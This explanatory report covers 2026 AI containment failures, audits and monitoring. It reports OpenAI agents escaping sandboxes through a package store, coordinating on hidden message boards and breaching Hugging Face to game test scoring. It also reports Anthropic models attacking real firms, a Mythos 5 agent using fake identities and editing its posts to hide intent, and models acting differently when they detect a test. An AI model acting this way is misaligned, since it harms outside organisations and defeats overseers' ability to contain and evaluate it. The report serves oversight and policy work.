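A developer can keep outsiders from stealing a model's weights and still lose control of what the model does. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on OpenAI's own computers, and nobody had stolen the model. The failure was in containment, the technical limits that keep an agent from reaching networks, files and tools it has no permission to use.

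A containment failure is in one respect easier to deal with than a theft, because the developer still holds the weights and can stop the agents by shutting down its own machines. But it has to know about the failure first, and OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face a week after it had ended.

### How developers confine an agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix a bug in its payroll program. It can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that holds a copy of the program and little else. It can limit the sandbox's network connections to a few approved addresses or none. It can give the agent narrow credentials, such as a key that gives access to the payroll code but not the bank account. It can also require a person's approval before the agent does anything risky, such as deleting records. In OpenAI's coding product, a second model can review such actions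 first and either block them or ask the user.

These limits make an agent less useful. Programmers constantly download ready-made software packages, and an agent that can't will fail at many ordinary tasks. OpenAI therefore let its sandboxed agents use an internal package store, which could connect to the internet to fetch packages. Many agents also used the same key to access it. A flaw in the store could let agents reach both the internet and each other, which is roughly what happened.

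### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its technical report on the incident describes the main one as an internal research model, which the company never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI switched off the software that normally blocks hacking requests to measure the most the models could do. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach, 93% were among those 198.

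#### Two months of warnings

The trouble had started in training on 8 May, when an agent with a spreadsheet task needed files it couldn't reach and tried unsuccessfully to get out through the package store. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using the store to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

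On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents crashed the store by overloading it. OpenAI then discovered that someone had gained administrator rights over the store. The company rebuilt it and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't realise the board existed or what it meant.

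Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees, admitting in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to a faster response.

#### The attack

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next from the records of about 1,300 agent runs and a copy of the message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

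OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to be isolated in its own sandbox. On 8 July some of them set up new message boards in the rebuilt store. About 1,200 agents joined the main board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They also divided up the work. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and "recruiters" persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the others something.

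On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face keys that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day agents used the keys and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its servers. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and went from a single foothold to administrator rights over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

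#### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

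On 19 July an alarm went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator rights over a group of servers. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face keys among the files the agents had saved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI announced this a day later.

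Some of the agents active on 19 July ran on a different internal model. They had found secret keys that the earlier agents left behind and used them to get administrator rights again. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have disabled those keys, so stopping an agent has to include cleaning up whatever it has left.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's technical report says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues reached the somewhat different conclusion that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring software would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

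OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Test design depends on what the agents are looking for. Keeping the answers off the internet may be enough if agents are looking only for those, but any organisation that might hold a clue becomes a target if they are trying to find out how the scoring works.

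Nothing suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped to write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many agents wrote in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. One agent hesitated because it had no authorisation, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

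OpenAI traces much of this to training. Developers reward a model when it completes a task, but the model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. One agent had to recreate some software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also thinks that training agents to work in teams taught them to look for teammates where there weren't supposed to be any.

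The numbers in this account are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that their records capture a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. The explanation of the agents' motives is less certain. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents ran on that same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the records also contained small passages that agents had faked, apparently while practising how to fool the scoring software.

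### Other containment failures in 2026

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment.

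Three models were involved, and they behaved differently.

- Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with the same name as a real website. It broke into the real company and got access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further in. Its reasoning had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
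- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The newest model stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic finds it encouraging that this model was the one that stopped, but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

The main cases at the two companies compare as follows.

| Developer and date | Who ran the test | What the agents reached | How it came to light | Delay before public disclosure |
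|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | OpenAI, during training | The internet, including Hugging Face accounts | An internal team noticed some of it in late May | More than two months |
| OpenAI, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Three days after the attack ended for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's own research servers | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm | Under six weeks |
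| Anthropic, from April | Anthropic, in Irregular's test environment | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic reviewed old records in July | About three months for the earliest case, six days after discovery |

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's routine monitoring caught a break-in at another organisation. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its own systems, and Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its systems would ever have caught the incidents. The victims might not have caught them either, since the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

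Agents can also exceed their limits when the network works as intended. In August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### How often containment fails

In these cases, containment failed at two of the leading developers. OpenAI's agents got out through previously unknown flaws, while Anthropic's models used a connection that people had left open by mistake. These cases aren't enough to show how common such failures are. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

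Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't really a failure rate. The total covers runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and Anthropic doesn't say in how many of them the connection was actually open. The six include only runs that ended in a break-in, not those in which a model went online and did nothing harmful. Four of the six also hit the same company because of the name someone had chosen for a fictional target.

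OpenAI's figures are also hard to turn into a rate. About 700 of tens of thousands of agents attacked Hugging Face, but they were following each other's messages, so this was arguably one failure that spread to 700 agents rather than 700 separate failures.

The tests were also unusually likely to go wrong because developers had given the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and had turned off the usual safeguards. Failures are probably much rarer when ordinary customers use the same models. But developers run an enormous number of tests, so even a very low failure rate would produce more incidents. OpenAI expects open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach comparable abilities soon.

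#### Human error or bad behaviour

All three Anthropic cases began with a human mistake, and on 30 July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models themselves, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, it wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

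The later view seems right, because false instructions can explain why a model attacked a real company at first, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the company was real. Still, a sealed sandbox would have prevented the break-ins whatever the model was inclined to do, and a sandbox is easier to inspect than a model's inclinations.

To investigate the source of the bad behaviour, Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave nearly as badly, and neither did several of the company's public models. This is good evidence that cheating in training can cause such behaviour, but not that it caused the July incidents, because the experiment used far more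 flawed exercises than a normal training run should contain.

When Anthropic checked the exercises used in its normal training runs in the spring, it found problems such as cheating opportunities, broken tasks or misconfiguration in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests, removed the package store from the affected research environment and, by 25 July, had ended all training and use of the research model. It says it now puts two separate layers of network limits around high-risk agents, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to get out. It also paused some training while it strengthened its security.

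OpenAI's other main change is to have software monitor the reasoning and actions of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when it uses tools during training and tests. When the software raises one of the most serious alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They now have to justify continuing, whereas in June the people on call let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

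According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company had improved the software specifically to recognise what the agents did in July. The software may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen yet.

OpenAI also found that its agents can be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they run with the instructions and software its customers get. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and in July a single agent found the keys that the others used.

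Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its hacking tests and built software that looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. It also reviewed records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of a sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had exploited several misconfigurations, but without compromising anything outside.

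The company asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. By default, a sandbox for hacking tests should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every test. Before the real test begins, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable, since agents given impossible tasks tend to look elsewhere for a solution. Instructions should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement can be false.

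These rules address what went wrong at Irregular, and most of them take little effort to follow. The rule on solvable tasks may be the hardest. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, though its creators hadn't meant to include any such targets.

#### Whether anyone has checked

Outsiders have examined what went wrong more closely than they have the fixes. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its main findings about the incident. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it made no important cuts beyond those they disclosed. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR.

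According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigations should go further and establish whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the root causes, and acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

OpenAI's limits failed again less than four weeks after it published its plan. According to the company, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, and the company stopped the run. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July breach. A government that wants to rely on such limits would therefore need inspectors to attack the sandbox with the newest models, and to repeat the tests whenever the models improve.

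## Audits and pre-release tests

Audits of a developer's sandbox differ in the access they need and in what they prove. A government could send inspectors to attack the sandbox once before a release, or keep them there to try again after every change. It could also rely on an auditor who only checks that the developer tests its own sandbox. Yet people call all of these "independent evaluation" or, as in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), "third-party assessment".

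### Tests, audits, certificates and inspections

A capability test measures what a model can do, or tends to do, in situations the testers set up. An audit compares a developer's systems and practices with a stated standard. In a certification, an approved body formally confirms that a product or organisation meets a standard, so that others don't need to repeat the work. In a standing inspection, inspectors have continuing access and can examine whatever has changed since they last looked.

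| Kind of check | Who usually pays | Access it needs | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Taxpayers for a public institute; donors or the developer for a private one | The model, with its safeguards on and off | These testers, using these methods, did not get the model to do anything dangerous |
| Audit | The developer | Internal documents, records and staff | The developer met the standard when the auditor looked |
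| Certification | Whoever applies for the certificate | The evidence from an audit or test | An approved body vouches for the result until the certificate expires or the product changes |
| Standing inspection | The government, often through fees on the industry | Continuing access to systems, records and staff | The inspectors have found no unresolved problem so far |

A developer can pass an audit and still fail a pre-release test. Before the July breach, an auditor whose standard required OpenAI to validate its sandbox would probably have passed it, but a tester who ran the newest agents against the package store might have found the flaw.

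An audit also can't be more demanding than its standard. California's SB 53 lets frontier developers write their own safety plans, so an auditor who checks compliance may only confirm that a company follows a weak plan. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a proposal to change this. It presented *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends that the state set baseline standards itself. A state agency wrote that report with advice from four outside experts.

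Certificates suit products that stay the same. A certificate for a frontier model might be out of date before a customer reads it, because developers often release a new model within months and can change the safeguards around an existing one in days.

### What UK AISI's 122 runs revealed

In July 2026 UK AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To test the limits of what the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' software for blocking hacking requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs (8%).

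In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 8% is an average, and the rate varied widely between models. Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). None came from the 44 runs with the other five models.

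Even the 21% figure is poor evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. One agent also left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. But some agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, and the test is very good evidence that such behaviour is possible.

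#### When every run is clean

Suppose nothing had gone wrong in any of the 122 runs. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of going wrong, the probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that a clean result can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this expression equal 0.05. For large *n*, it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

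For 122 runs, 3/*n* is about 2.5%, so an agent that passes every run might still fail about once in every 40. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would most likely go unseen, since the probability that it doesn't appear in 122 runs is 0.999¹²², or about 89%.

| Clean runs | Highest fault rate still compatible with the result | Chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
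| 44 | 6.8% | 96% |
| 122 | 2.5% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The first row applies to the five models that did nothing wrong in July, assuming they all have the same fault rate. Their record doesn't show that they are safe, although it looks much better than Mythos 5's. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs would appear about 1,000 times in a million tasks.

Testers can improve their chances of finding bad behaviour by trying to provoke it, for example with the safeguards off, instead of sampling ordinary tasks. The percentages are then useless as estimates of everyday risk, but a government deciding whether to permit a release may care more about whether a model can deceive a stranger than about exactly how often it does.

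More runs also take more time, and developers allow testers very little. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four and had to examine less than it had planned. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing organisation, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

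#### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, again with the developer's blocking software off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack breaks into systems by tampering with software they rely on.

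According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, the share of misaligned outcomes in one of OpenAI's own computer-use tests fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. That is a more than fivefold improvement, but Astra did more than four times worse than its predecessor on another test.

Both results can be right, since a model that follows instructions better in everyday work may also be more capable and persistent when someone asks it to hack. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's figures would have misjudged the more dangerous use. Any rule that requires developers to "pass a safety test" should specify the test and who runs it.

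#### Models that recognise a test

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Testers increasingly have reason to doubt this. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR, wrote that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly.

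Running more tests doesn't help with this problem. A model might fail in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.01% of the tasks it identifies as tests. A tester who ran 3,000 such tests would see no failures about 74% of the time, and would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was at most 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate in real tasks.

A model can also look worse than it is when it believes it is being tested. When Mythos 5 published a malicious package during Anthropic's tests, it had concluded that it was in a simulation. Astra may have carried out some of its simulated attacks for a similar reason. AISI could not establish when the agents in its July runs understood that they were acting in the real world, and describes the evidence as mixed.

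Testers therefore have to trade realism against safety. A sealed simulation protects the public from the agent, but the agent may detect that it is in a simulation. The July test used the real internet, which made it more realistic but also meant that someone outside the test had to fend off the attack.

Tests still have value despite these problems. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, told NPR that test results are still among the best evidence about the safety of AI models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there was now "pretty strong evidence" that current models, when they cheat at a task, aren't pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. This is useful to know, but it doesn't rule out harm from the cheating itself, as in the Hugging Face incident.

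### The audit rules of 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws that regulate AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind one of them, said that the industry shouldn't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither law requires a developer to get an audit, as the legal summary in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

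| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires audits of frontier developers by outsiders | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Requires auditors to register | Law; registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Creates a voluntary state credential for auditors | Law; criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
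| FRONTIER Act | Would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers | Bill in Congress |
| White House Accord | Commits the companies that signed it to hire an external auditor | Voluntary; due by 31 December 2026 |
| Developers' own promises | Give "embedded" evaluators access to internal systems | Voluntary; Anthropic and OpenAI have each announced partners |

Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Until its requirement takes effect, only their own promises commit frontier developers in the United States to using an outside auditor. The EU AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them.

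OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a congressional bill by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* describes a bill that six House members from both parties proposed in July. It would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and the Commerce Department would accredit the auditors.

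The Accord has the closest deadline. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by 31 January, and they promised to have minimum internal standards in place by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

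#### Who counts as an auditor

From 2029, anyone in California who sells or carries out an audit that a company needs to comply with state AI law must be registered. To register, an auditor must list its qualifications and describe its procedures. It may not have a financial or other interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically meet some of these requirements, according to Mondaq. Accountants may be very good at checking whether a company followed its procedures, but few would know how to get an agent to attack a package store.

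SB 813 adds a higher tier, the "independent verification organisation". Applicants will have to show expertise in AI risks and how to measure them. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier auditor bill described such organisations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a system exceeded the legal minimum.

Nobody can hold this credential yet because the state hasn't set the criteria. The original deadline for certifying these organisations was January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Newsom brought the work forward in an executive order on 18 September. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the order also requires the agency to complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027.

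Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigned for such credentials, told NPR that the field of candidates consists of only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of them could not do a complete audit alone. Guidelines by the Center for Democracy and Technology call for expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for an examination of the company's internal incentives.

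California gives developers a reason to buy audits voluntarily, because a court can treat an audit under SB 813 as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm that a model caused. This might make audits common well before any law requires them. It could also lead companies to look for the cheapest audit that a court will accept. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

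#### Embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. If this worked as described, it would be close to an ongoing inspection, except that the developer would choose the inspectors and could dismiss them.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator in mid-September. Accenture also has a business arrangement with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, so an unfavourable finding by its evaluators could hurt its own sales. The press releases announcing the partnership did not mention this, according to NPR.

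OpenAI named four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks.

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, that concentrate on OpenAI's largest training run of a certain type (reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards).
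- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. This is much more access than a few days with a finished model, and it could, for example, have let an outsider notice in May that agents were leaving each other notes in the package store.

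Critics say this access is much less than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

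The approved list matters because OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, two of whom believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, employees who notice something worrying now have a reason not to tell an assessor. A law protecting conversations with assessors would help more than a promise of access.

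### Whether developers should choose their auditors

Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The testimony is fairly strong because his employer would benefit from looking independent. METR accepts free computing power and early access to models from developers, but no other payment. If METR feels this pressure, an auditor that depends on developers' fees should feel it more.

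Bauer-Kahan says she has heard the same from other evaluators, who told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). None of this shows that any evaluator has hidden a finding, but a reader of a mild report would find it hard to tell whether one had.

Evaluators may also be biased against developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long warned about the dangers of AI. A developer might reasonably object if the government assigned it an auditor who opposed its whole business.

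#### What finance has tried

Companies listed on American exchanges have needed independent audits since the 1930s, and they pay their own auditors. The weakness of this arrangement became widely known in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved years of misleading accounts. Andersen had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

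The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 let companies keep paying their own auditors. But it barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required independent directors to choose the auditor, and set up a public body to inspect audit firms. Under a similar rule, Accenture would probably have to choose between evaluating Anthropic and promoting Anthropic's products.

Bond ratings are a worse precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted, as Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio. She wants governments and companies to pay AI evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. The Federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and organise their funding.

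The best evidence for changing who picks the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

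The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Repeating a measurement from a chimney is also much easier than repeating a judgment about whether a model is deceptive.

#### California's proposal and the objections to it

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* recommends that California license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that aren't independent or competent enough. Licensed organisations would assess developers continuously, with sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning the auditors itself. These measures and the shutdown powers in the same report would need new legislation.

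Having the state assign auditors would remove much of the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor who wrote a harsh report about OpenAI could still get the next assignment. The state would have to assign work fairly, and an auditor who depends on the governor's office might hesitate to contradict the governor.

One objection is cost. The Next Web reports that the Hugging Face investigation by METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of AI processing. OpenAI provided it for free. Twenty-five investigations of that size would use up the $10 million that Congress gave CAISI for the year. But $400,000 is trivial for OpenAI, so the obvious remedy is a compulsory fee paid into a common fund. California's proposal includes a surcharge on audit fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service.

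A better objection is that audits put secrets at risk. Auditors with deep access learn how to build the next model, which makes them targets for spies. A developer will worry more about this if it can't choose the auditors. But accountants and nuclear inspectors also handle secrets, under rules on confidentiality and background checks. Giving regulators the complete findings and the public a redacted version would also improve on Anthropic's August report, in which the company itself decided what to redact.

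The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. If only two or three organisations can examine an unreleased model for deception, the state has little choice about whom to send. Having the state assign evaluators would still help, because METR would no longer have to worry about whether OpenAI invites it back. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging companies to give several groups access on the same terms as their own safety staff. That would let the groups check each other's work, but it would spread the few experts even more thinly.

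Even if auditors improve, someone still has to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen, who led responsible AI strategy at Meta and now works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". AB 1405 requires each audit report to list remedies for the deficiencies it identifies, but Mondaq's account of the law mentions no requirement that the developer apply them.

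## Monitoring and incident reporting

An audit examines a developer at one point in time, whereas monitoring tracks a system continuously while it is in use, to catch misuse or unauthorised actions. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An auditor who had approved the company's safeguards in May would not have known about the break-in, but software monitoring the agent's network connections could have stopped it.

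Monitoring software can check customers' requests, the model's answers and an agent's written reasoning, record what the agent does, or measure how much computing power someone uses. If it runs in real time, it can block an action. Developers can also search old records, which may reveal a break-in after it has happened.

### Who can see what

| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
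|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its agents' commands and connections, their written reasoning, customers' requests | What people do with copies of its model on their own computers |
| Cloud provider | Who the customer is and how much computing they use | What the customer's model is doing |
| Victim | Unusual activity on its own systems | Who is behind it, and whether it is an AI |
| Government | What the others report and what its intelligence agencies find | Most of what happens inside a developer |

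These views are hard to combine. After the July breach, Hugging Face knew someone had broken in but not who, while OpenAI had records of its agents breaking in but hadn't noticed.

Cloud providers could tell a government about developers it doesn't know about. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models that could be used maliciously, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ* (2024). Such reports would reveal a large training run but probably not a dangerous agent, because running an agent takes far less computing power and looks like ordinary commercial use.

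### Warning signs of a loss of control

Observers also need to know what to look for. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. In Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), *AI Loss of Control Risk*, an "indicator" is a behaviour to watch for, and an "indication" is evidence that it has occurred. There are seven indicators:

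- Scheming: pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to obey.
- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable users, or getting people or other AI systems to help it escape its limits.
- Deception: creating false beliefs, for example by hiding abilities during a test.
- Self-preservation: resisting shutdown, correction or replacement.
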